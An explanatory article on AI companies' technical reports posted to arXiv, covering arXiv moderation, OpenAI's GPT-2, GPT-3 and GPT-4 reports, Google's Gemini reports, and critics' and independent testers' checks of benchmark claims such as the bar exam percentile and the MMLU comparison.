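# AI companies' technical reports on arXiv and the criticism that they are marketing

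## What a company technical report is and what arXiv checks

When an AI company launches a large new model, it often publishes a long document about it called a technical report. The report is formatted like a research paper, with an abstract, numbered sections, tables, references and sometimes hundreds of authors. The company usually does not submit it for peer review, in which independent experts assess a paper and can demand changes before a journal or conference publishes it. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek have posted such reports on arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free online server for preprints, which are papers made public before peer review or without it.

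Critics call these reports marketing, arguing that they look like research but leave out what a reader would need to check them. Defenders answer that companies are entitled to keep trade secrets, that some details are unsafe to publish, and that a partial report is better than none.

Companies also publish model cards and system cards, either alongside a technical report or in place of one. A model card is a short structured summary of a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer account of a released model's risks, safety tests and safeguards.

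### What the moderators look at

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that until then the big institutes mailed paper copies of their preprints only to their friends. The server now holds more than three million papers in eight fields, including computer science.

Registered users can submit papers to arXiv for free. Before a paper appears, volunteer moderators with an advanced degree in the field check that it falls within arXiv's subjects, is in the right category, and contains original or substantive research of interest to specialists. They also check its sections, figures and references, and whether its tone is neutral enough. On its page *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv lists news items, opinion pieces and presentation slides among the things it typically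 refuses. It would therefore refuse a press release, but might accept the same claims written as a research article.

Moderators do not rerun experiments or judge whether the results are true. arXiv tells readers that moderation is not peer review, that submitters alone are responsible for the contents, and that hosting a paper does not imply approval of its methods or results. Its policy lets moderators decline a paper for falsified content or serious misrepresentation of data, but they would rarely be able to notice either. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that an established author's next paper usually passes, and that the moderator mostly glances at the title and abstract and often knows the people involved. Ginsparg, in an interview with Singh (2025), called the filter "career review" rather than peer review. Staff of a leading AI laboratory do well under career review, but it does not establish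 whether their model achieved the scores they report.

### Whether the recent rules reach company reports

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since late 2025, mainly because AI tools have made papers so easy to write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, put the number of submissions in September 2026 at 40,363, about double the figure of two years earlier.

The computer science section acted first. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that the section would consider review articles (surveys of existing work) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media reported that arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of old rules rather than a new policy. A report on a new model is neither type of paper, and The Decoder noted that the change does not affect regular research papers.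 The rule would therefore apply to a Google employee's survey of the field, or to an essay on AI policy, but Google could still post a report on its own model without peer review.

In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with at most three in process at once. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon, the count covers all subject categories and includes rejected papers, but excludes papers that a co-author submits. The limit applies to company staff but hardly constrains them, because a model report with hundreds of authors has hundreds of possible submitters. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large scientific collaborations to get around the limit in the same way. The limit did not immediately reduce submissions. arXiv received about 42,000 papers that October, according to Times Higher Education's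 *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

A company is more likely to be affected by the backlog itself. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that good papers can wait days or weeks because moderators are busy with bad ones. Gault also reports that new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing author since January 2026, and that in May arXiv announced one-year bans for submitting careless AI-generated text. A ban requires what Sigurðsson described to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that do not exist. That rule would cover a company report with invented references, but none of these rules prohibits a company from keeping its training data secret.

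### Why companies post there

Speed is the obvious reason to skip peer review. Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020) argue that early posting benefits researchers and that authors alone should decide whether to do it. They say that three to six months understates the usual wait for review, and suggest one to three years because good conferences reject most submissions. No company will hold back a product that long. Some reports go through review long after launch, as DeepSeek's R1 report did at *Nature*.

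A company can publish a report faster on its own website than on arXiv, so speed does not explain the choice of arXiv. arXiv warns on its page *Availability of submissions* that moderation can cause delays. It also will not issue a paper's identifier in advance, so a company cannot count on having one for its launch announcement.

Unlike a company's website, arXiv provides a permanent, citable record. Each paper gets a fixed identifier, and arXiv considers removing a paper only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. Mishkin and colleagues stress that posting provides dated proof of priority and attracts citations. They cite a finding that papers posted before acceptance collected 65% more citations in the following year than papers posted after it. That is a correlation among ordinary research papers, and it may arise because authors post their best work early. Company reports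 do get cited, though. The report on Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 11,000 citations without having passed peer review. The permanence also helps critics, since a company cannot quietly take down a claim that turns out badly.

There is evidence that companies publish research to help with recruitment, but it is indirect. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) draw on earlier studies to list attracting talent among the reasons companies publish. Another reason they give is that the technology giants worked in adjacent markets and did not compete much. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek now compete directly by selling models for the same tasks, which may be a large part of why some of them publish less about their methods.

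The last motive, wanting to look scholarly, is an inference. No company has a reason to admit to it, and the effect would exist even if nobody intended it. Discussing papers written by chatbots, Ginsparg told Singh that reviewers subliminally take good prose as a sign of good work. A company with professional writers and designers can benefit from the same habit.

### What a report contains and what a reader can do with it

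A full report has six main parts. Few companies now fill in all of them.

| Part | Typical contents | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Type of network, number of layers, number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) | Whether the model's size fits its stated cost |
| Data | Sources, quantity, filtering | Whether test questions could have leaked into training |
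| Compute | Chips, running time, total calculations | Cost and energy use, and whether the figures agree with each other |
| Training method | Settings, stages, use of human feedback | Whether the technique works on someone else's model |
| Benchmark scores | Results on standard tests, next to rivals' results | Whether an outsider who runs the same test gets the same result |
| Safety tests | Attempts to draw out harmful answers, and how often they worked | Whether the same attempts work on the released model |

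Readers can check some reported figures with simple arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. Each parameter requires roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects it. For GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, *N* was 175 billion and *D* was 300 billion. That gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³. The match shows that the figures are consistent, though not that they are true. Readers cannot make this check when a company withholds all three numbers.

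A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. The most prominent one in the 2023 reports is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model's MMLU score can vary with how the tester asks the questions. In 5-shot prompting, the tester shows the model five solved examples before the real question. The tester can also have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought, which often raises the score. Two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same procedure. Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can inflate a score under any procedure.

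Reproducing a model and verifying its score are different checks that are easy to confuse. Reproducing a model means building another one from the description and getting similar performance, which takes the architecture, the data, the method and a great deal of money. Verifying a score means running the test again on the company's own model. An outsider can do this without knowing how the company built the model, but needs access to it and to the questions, prompts and grading rules.

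A report that discloses little can still contain scores that anyone can verify. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so outsiders can repeat the test for as long as they like, even if the training data is secret. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the company's product or interface, so they can repeat the test only until the company changes or retires the model. A confirmed score may still be partly due to contamination (test material in the training data), and outsiders would normally need to see the training data to settle that.

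### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's early reports show that one kind of checking can happen without the other. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 with a paper by Radford and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which OpenAI posted only as its own technical report. The paper gave the sizes of four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and explained how the team had collected the training text, about eight million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted. It did not give the length of the training run or the compute used. OpenAI did not release the text collection. It also withheld the largest model at first, saying that people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text, and released the larger versions in stages, the last in November 2019.

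Some researchers saw this as publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, publicly accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and getting in the way of reproducibility. The charge about reproducibility turned out to be only partly fair, because the paper, despite its gaps, described the model well enough for others to rebuild it. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, announced that they had rebuilt the full-size model using about $50,000 worth of computing.

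The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown and colleagues, went onto arXiv in May 2020. It listed the layers, batch sizes and learning rates of eight models, the total compute, and the share of each data source in the training mix, though it identified two book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2". In a long section on contamination, the team admitted that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. The paper went through peer review at the NeurIPS conference, which gave it a best paper award.

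OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters. Outsiders could use the model only through a commercial interface, and OpenAI shut down the original version in January 2024, so they can no longer rerun the paper's tests on the original model. Anyone can still download GPT-2. But the paper described GPT-3 in enough detail for researchers at Meta to build a model of the same size in 2022, with roughly comparable results. Three years after GPT-3, OpenAI declined to disclose even the size of GPT-4.

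Mishkin and colleagues defend this way of publishing. They point out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 set off a wide public discussion of bias and long-term impact, and they doubt that three conference reviews would have done the same. They are probably right about that, but people debating a model's possible effects on society on Twitter are not checking its scores, and the people who did check GPT-2 relied on the details in the paper.

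### Four complaints under one word

"Marketing" covers at least four complaints about company reports, and a report can be guilty of one and innocent of the rest.

The complaint about missing methods is the easiest to settle, because a reader can see what a report leaves out. Without the methods, other scientists cannot reproduce the work and will find it hard to learn from, though the reported scores may still be correct.

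Even if a company publishes its model's architecture, outsiders cannot check a score if the company ran the test on a version it never released, used private questions, or left the prompts out of the report.

A comparison can be selective even if every number in the table is correct. The company may have chosen benchmarks on which its model wins, left out the strongest rival, or tested its own model with the best procedure and a rival's with an ordinary one. Readers can spot the last of these in the footnotes if the company states its procedures. To spot the first two, they need some knowledge of what else the company could have reported.

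The last of the four faults is promotional language, such as "state-of-the-art", "unprecedented", or an abstract that reads like a launch announcement. It is the most visible fault but probably the least harmful, because readers can discount an adjective more easily than they can make up for a missing baseline. It is also the only one of the four that arXiv's moderators clearly have a rule against.

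## OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report

OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* on its website on March 14, 2023, the day it launched GPT-4, and on arXiv the next day. More than half of the report's 98 pages are a system card. The rest is laid out like a conference paper, with OpenAI as the sole author and a list of staff and their jobs at the back.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

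OpenAI gave only a few facts about how it built GPT-4. The model is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, and it learned by predicting the next token. OpenAI trained it on public data, such as data from the internet, and on data licensed from other companies. OpenAI then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers that people would rate highly.

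In a section headed "Scope and Limitations of this Technical Report", OpenAI declined to go further. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, and gave no more details about:

- the architecture, including the model's size
- the hardware
- the training compute
- the construction of the dataset
- the training method

Benchmark scores and safety tests therefore make up most of the document. Readers cannot repeat the arithmetic that worked for GPT-3.

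OpenAI was much more open about the model's performance, including where it was poor. GPT-4's rating on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, put it below the 5th percentile of human competitors. It scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take. One chart shows that fine-tuning made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right. OpenAI also printed sample prompts and released Evals, its software for testing models.

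Some of the scores come from versions of GPT-4 that the public could not use. The headline MMLU result was 86.4% with 5-shot prompting, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and Google later used it as the main comparison when it launched Gemini. OpenAI measured that score on the base model, meaning GPT-4 before RLHF, so outsiders could not check it directly. OpenAI reported that the base and released versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, averaging 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed much more. The microeconomics score, for example, fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, though that exam had only 30 questions.

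### The scaling claim

The part of the report most like ordinary research is about prediction. A company can afford only one training run of GPT-4's size, so it wants to know in advance how the run will turn out. OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models trained in the same way. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The formula was

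*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is the training compute and *L* is the final loss. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, *aC*^*b*, is the part that more compute can remove. The exponent *b* is negative, so this part shrinks as *C* grows, and *a* sets its size.

The following numbers are invented to show how the method works. A company trains three small models, each with 100 times the compute of the one before, and wants to predict the results of a run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest.

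| Invented run | Compute *C* | Loss *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 100 | 2.0 |
| Largest test run | 10,000 | 1.6 |
| Full-size model (predicted) | 100,000,000 | 1.3 |

The loss falls by 0.8 and then by 0.4, so each hundredfold increase in compute lowers it half as much as the one before. The full-size model is two more hundredfold increases away. If the pattern holds, they lower the loss by 0.2 and then 0.1, to 1.3. With further increases, the loss would approach 1.2, which is *c*. The fitted formula is *L* = 1.6 × *C*^−0.15 + 1.2. A formula without *c*, fitted to the two larger test runs, would have predicted a loss of about 1.0 for the full-size model, which is too low.

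OpenAI fitted its prediction curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the plotted curve passes almost exactly through GPT-4's result. OpenAI said it made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started and used no partial results.

Readers cannot reproduce the fit shown in the plot. The plot gives each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, not as an actual amount. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code and did not release the small models or publish its values for *a*, *b* and *c*. Readers must also take OpenAI's word for when it fitted the curve, which matters because a curve fitted after the run would look just as good.

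OpenAI made a similar prediction about HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a plot for only the third-easiest group. OpenAI said the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Mentioning the exception was honest, but readers would have learned more from plots for all six groups.

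### The bar exam

The report's most famous claim, made in its abstract, is that GPT-4 passed a mock bar exam and ranked in roughly the top tenth of "test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked both the score and the percentile. The percentile had no clear source, because the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles and none of the score tables that OpenAI cited covered the bar exam. Martínez found a likely origin in a footnote to an early paper by the people from the legal software company Casetext and Stanford University's CodeX centre who had run the test for OpenAI. They had used a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". Illinois used to publish such charts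 for its own, similar exam, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

February is a poor month for the comparison. Most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July, and they score lower than the July group. The middle score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez worked out where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
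|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row, but its percentile falls because each group contains fewer weak candidates than the one above. Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are retaking the exam, so leaving them out lowers GPT-4's rank further. No official score distribution exists for first-time takers, so Martínez assumed a bell curve, took its average from official data, and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate.

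For the last row, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. By his estimates 31% of first-time takers fall below it. GPT-4 beat 62% of first-time takers, so it beat 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract has 48th for this group, but the arithmetic supports 45th.)

The July figure is probably the fairest correction, because OpenAI's claim was about "test takers". The last row instead compares GPT-4 with newly qualified lawyers, and even that comparison needs some caution, because candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark and many may not try to.

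The score of 298 held up better. Half of it comes from multiple-choice questions, which Martínez ran 50 times with various settings. GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% in the original test. But accuracy depended on the prompt. It was 70.9% when Martínez simply asked for an answer and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples.

Martínez had less confidence in the essay score. The original graders were lawyers without training in bar exam grading. They reported no scoring guide and compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers whose scores were unpublished. They did have other lawyers grade some essays blind, and those lawyers gave the same marks or higher. Since GPT-4's 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark, the essay score would have to be badly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed.

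OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion about GPT-4's bar exam percentile by stating which group of test takers it used for comparison. The claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% is still in the abstract on arXiv.

### Contamination in GPT-4's tests

GPT-4's exam scores would also be misleading if the model had seen the questions in training. OpenAI checked for this by removing spaces and symbols from each question, picking three random strings of 50 characters, and searching the training data for them. If it found any of them, it counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the exam score without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

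OpenAI found no overlap for the bar exam, 39% for the LSAT (the law school admission test) and 100% for the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, which left no clean questions to compare. Removing the contaminated questions raised GPT-4's LSAT score from 163 to 169. Across all the exams, removing them raised scores about as often as it lowered them, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect.

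That conclusion depends on how well the check sorted the questions. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an AI Snake Oil article by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, calls the method "superficial and sloppy". The check would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers, and would put it in the clean group. The two groups' scores could then look alike even if memorisation helped.

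OpenAI ran a similar check on standard AI benchmarks. It found 25% of HumanEval and about 21% of DROP, a reading comprehension test, in the training data, and reported that leaving those questions out hardly changed GPT-4's scores. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had also got into the training data by accident, and OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. OpenAI also deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice problems that come separately from the test questions in two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, the latter made up of school mathematics problems.

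Training on practice problems is legitimate, but it makes the report's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on GSM-8K uneven. GPT-4 scored 92.0% after that training and with chain-of-thought prompting, while GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% with ordinary 5-shot prompting. OpenAI disclosed both differences and advised readers not to treat GPT-4's result as purely few-shot.

Kapoor and Narayanan used a better test for memorisation, comparing GPT-4's performance on Codeforces problems from before and after September 2021, when its training data mostly stopped. The programmer Horace He had already found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Kapoor and Narayanan found that it regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the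 problem had appeared.

A sudden rise in difficulty that week is unlikely, so memorisation is by far the best explanation. But the Codeforces rating in the report is not inflated, because OpenAI used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did badly. Kapoor and Narayanan did not show that the other exam scores were wrong, because they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date and could not search the training data.

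### The dispute over the report

William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that the report's length and layout made it feel academic, although it described "literally nothing". He accepted that OpenAI had the right to stop rivals from copying its model, and said he would simply have been sceptical of an ordinary company boast, but he objected to OpenAI's attempt to "masquerade as research".

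Falcon also said that outsiders had no way to validate the benchmark results. This is true of the scaling predictions and the scores of the unreleased base model, but Martínez's multiple-choice test later showed that the general claim was too strong.

In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, objected most to the secrecy about training data. He argued that people need to know what biases a model's data contains before they can decide where not to use the model. He also suspected that OpenAI wanted to protect itself from lawsuits, a motive it had not mentioned. Artists were already suing Stability AI, a maker of image generators, and they could find their pictures in its training data because the dataset was public. Nobody could search OpenAI's data that way. Schmidt was guessing about the motive, but the secrecy gave OpenAI a legal advantage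 whether or not it intended one.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", posted on arXiv the week after the launch, described experiments with an early version of GPT-4. It suggested that the model could be seen as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He argued that nobody could test the claim without the training data, because the model might have memorized its answers. Outsiders also could not rerun the experiments on the version that Microsoft had used.

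Like Falcon, Marcus accepted that companies have secrets. He did not expect Coca-Cola to publish its formula, but he would not give the company scientific credit for an advance that nobody could examine. He thought the comparison did not hold for safety, because a language model, unlike a soft drink, can give people fatal medical advice.

Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quotes an interview with The Verge in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, defended the secrecy. He said GPT-4 had taken "pretty much all of OpenAI working together for a very long time" and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work openly in its early years, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

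The report lists competition and safety side by side as reasons for withholding details, but Sutskever was more candid when he spoke to Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says ...*. He said the secrecy was mainly about competition, and that safety would become a reason as later models grew more capable. The competition argument applies to everything OpenAI withheld, while the safety argument is strongest for details that would help someone build a dangerous model and much weaker for a list of data sources.

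### The promise of outside access and the late peer review

OpenAI said in the report that it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It named nobody and set no date, and no such adviser or advice appears to have become public.

OpenAI has since let outside groups test models before launch. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 and received some background information from OpenAI. That access is useful, but METR's job was to assess the model's risks, not to advise OpenAI on what to publish.

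The report also received a kind of peer review, though OpenAI was not obliged to act on it. *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues, 2024) collects comments on the arXiv version from 12 reviewers in six countries. *PLOS Digital Health* published it in January 2024, ten months after GPT-4's launch. Most of the reviewers' concerns were about medicine.

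They were kinder than the critics on social media. They praised the breadth of the testing and the system card, and saw "a significant commitment to transparency". They mainly objected that readers could not judge the model's biases without knowing what data it was trained on, who had rated its answers, and what instructions the raters were given. They also wanted OpenAI to say more about privacy and copyright, and to estimate how certain the model's answers were. They noted that multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to how a model will do when people ask it for short written answers.

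But the reviewers read the report without testing the model. Gallifant and colleagues repeat in their introduction that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers, and extend the claim to "numerous bodies of knowledge", although the bar exam percentile was already doubtful. Martínez found the problem with that percentile by tracing it to its source, which reviewers often don't have time to do.

### OpenAI's later system cards

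In early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded less sure about secrecy. When a user asked in a Reddit question-and-answer session whether he would consider publishing OpenAI's research, Altman said he was in favour of the idea, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss and posted their model card on arXiv. According to the card, the larger model has about 117 billion parameters in 36 layers and took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train. OpenAI could not have hidden the size, since anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but it chose to disclose the training time. It described the training data only in general terms.

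GPT-5, a closed model, followed within days. OpenAI published the model's system card on its website at launch and on arXiv months later. It has also published later system cards on its website.

The GPT-5 card says slightly more about data than the 2023 GPT-4 report did. Besides public and third-party sources, it lists material from users, human trainers and researchers, and it mentions filtering to reduce personal information. It also says that the reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning to think before they answer. Like the GPT-4 report, it leaves out the model's size, the training compute and the hardware. It is mostly about safety tests and, unlike the GPT-4 report, has no section explaining what OpenAI withheld and why.

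## Google's Gemini reports

Google launched its Gemini models on December 6, 2023. It published the technical report, *Gemini*, on its website the same day and on arXiv about two weeks later. The report covers three model sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. Google claimed in the abstract that Ultra, the largest, had beaten the best previous results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. These were 10 of the 12 text benchmarks and all 20 for images, video and speech.

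Google disclosed slightly more about how it built Gemini than OpenAI had about GPT-4. It said that it trained the models on its own TPUs, and it gave parameter counts for the two versions of Nano (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion) but not for Pro or Ultra. It described the training data only as web documents, books, code, images, audio and video. Google released Pro at launch but did not release Ultra until February 2024, so for two months the public could not check any of Ultra's 30 benchmark wins.

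### The MMLU comparison

Google publicized Ultra's score of 90.0% on MMLU more than any other result, and Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* repeated the figure on launch day. GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, and the benchmark's creators put human experts at 89.8%, so Google could say that Ultra was the first model to beat them. But GPT-4's score was the 5-shot result from OpenAI's report, while Google had tested Ultra with a different method, which it called CoT@32.

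"CoT" stands for chain of thought, and 32 is the number of chains the model writes for each question. A common mistake is to read it as 32-shot prompting, in which the model would see 32 solved examples. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. The tester counts the answers. If the most common one has a large enough share of the 32, it becomes the final answer.
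3. If not, the tester ignores all 32 and uses the answer that the model gives directly, without written reasoning.

Suppose the right answer to a question is C and the required share is 60% (an invented figure). Of the 32 chains, 3 end in A, 15 in B, 12 in C and 2 in D. B has the most votes, but only 47% of them, so the tester falls back on the direct answer. If that is C, the model gets the question right, whereas a simple vote would have chosen B.

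Google printed the 5-shot and CoT@32 scores of both models in the report's main table, and two further comparisons in an appendix:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, as each company reported it | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One direct answer, in Google's tests | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Simple vote among 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| CoT@32 | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra leads only in the last row. The fallback on the direct answer adds five points to Ultra's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's. Google's explanation is that written reasoning can make answers worse when a model is inconsistent. That is plausible, and Google did tune the required share separately for each model. But Google invented the rule and may have chosen it because it suited Gemini.

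GPT-4 probably scored lower in the second row because Google tested a different version. The 86.4% came from an unreleased base model that Google could not use. The two models nearly tied when each gave one direct answer.

Ultra's lead of 0.24 percentage points over human experts was also small, equal to about 34 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions. Ultra generated about 450,000 chains of thought to reach its score, or about 32 per question, while a chatbot user normally gets one answer to a question.

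Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told critics that the technical report contained a like-for-like comparison, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It’s Better Than GPT-4?*. The report did contain one, but the uneven comparison was in the launch blog post, which had many more readers.

In its Gemini report, Google wrote that Ultra's 94.4% on GSM-8K, a school mathematics benchmark, beat a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique". But the report's table lists different techniques for the two scores. Ultra's came from a vote among 32 answers, while GPT-4's 92% came from 5-shot prompting with a chain of thought. GPT-4 had also trained on practice problems.

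Elsewhere Google was unusually frank. It reported that Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while GPT-4 scored 95.3%. It also reported that Ultra's score rose to 96.0%, though with a different prompt, after a hundred more training steps on web pages related to the benchmark's practice material. A company could easily use such training to overtake a competitor's score without disclosing it.

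Microsoft responded within a week with *Steering at the Frontier* (2023), which described Medprompt, a prompting method its researchers had first developed for medical questions. With an extended version of Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.10% on MMLU against Ultra's 90.04%, a difference of about eight questions. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* noted that Microsoft also published scripts to help others reproduce its results.

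The AI researcher Nathan Lambert criticised both Google and Microsoft in the Interconnects article *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*. Microsoft could not run its new method on Gemini Ultra, so it could not know whether Ultra would have scored higher still. Lambert wrote that without a fair comparison, "the numbers are marketing, not science".

Lambert's argument works well against Microsoft but less well against Google, which had tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API and reported the results. He also wrongly called Ultra's score 32-shot. But his complaint about Google's launch chart is fair, because the chart used only the method on which Ultra won.

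Google also released a six-minute video in which Gemini appeared to talk with a person in real time about what it saw. The video was staged, and Oriol Vinyals, a technical lead on the project, said afterwards that it illustrated what such products "could look like".

### An independent test of Gemini Pro

Outsiders could test Pro almost immediately. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared it with two OpenAI models and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, tested every model on ten datasets with the same prompts, and published their code and data. They also consulted the Gemini team and in some cases used its suggested prompts, when these worked better for all the models.

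Google had reported that Pro outperformed GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The new test reversed the order on all four of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Pro (Google) | GPT-3.5 (Google) | Pro (Akter and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Akter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5-shot | 71.8% | 70% | 65.2% | 67.8% |
| BIG-Bench-Hard (reasoning) | 75.0% | 66.6% | 67.5% | 71.0% |
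| GSM-8K (mathematics) | 86.5% | 57.1% | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 74.4% |

Gemini Pro's scores fell by 7 to 10 points, but on the last two benchmarks the rise in GPT-3.5's scores matters more. Google had used figures from OpenAI's March 2023 report, and OpenAI had since updated GPT-3.5. On GSM-8K, Google had also based Pro's score on a vote among 32 of its answers and compared it with GPT-3.5's ordinary 5-shot score.

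The lower scores for Pro do not prove that Google misreported its own results. Akter and colleagues attributed the MMLU gap to sensitivity to prompts. They also marked strictly, counting a 5-shot answer as wrong unless its first character was the right letter. Pro also chose D too often on multiple-choice questions.

The test changed between versions, too. The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* quotes the first version, in which Pro scored 64.1% on MMLU and beat Mixtral on every task. In the second version, Pro scored 65.2% on MMLU, below Mixtral's 68.8%. The conclusion about GPT-3.5 stayed the same, but the changes are a reason to be as careful with an outsider's preprint as with a company's.

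Google's safety filters blocked some questions, which complicated the results. According to The Decoder, the researchers at first marked missing answers as wrong. In the second version, they switched the filters off and reported their effect separately. With the filters on, Gemini Pro answered more than 95% of the questions in most MMLU subjects, but only 28% of those on human sexuality.

Google's service still blocked many requests in the translation test. On the requests that got through, Pro scored 53.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 52.4, but on the full set Pro scored 21.7 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 40.0. The blocked requests were probably harder than average, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell too. The score on unblocked requests better measures how well Pro translates, though customers would have got results closer to the full-set score.

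### The Gemini 2.5 report

Google posted a report on Gemini 1.5 in 2024 and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) in July 2025. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 as an "experimental" model without a model card, and added a short card in mid-April. The public had been using the model for more than three months when the report appeared.

Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, criticised the card as sparse and late. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing. Google defended the delay by saying the model was still experimental, which is a weak excuse because anyone could use it. In its tests, Google found that the model had not reached any of the capability levels it considers dangerous, but had set off an early warning about help with cyberattacks.

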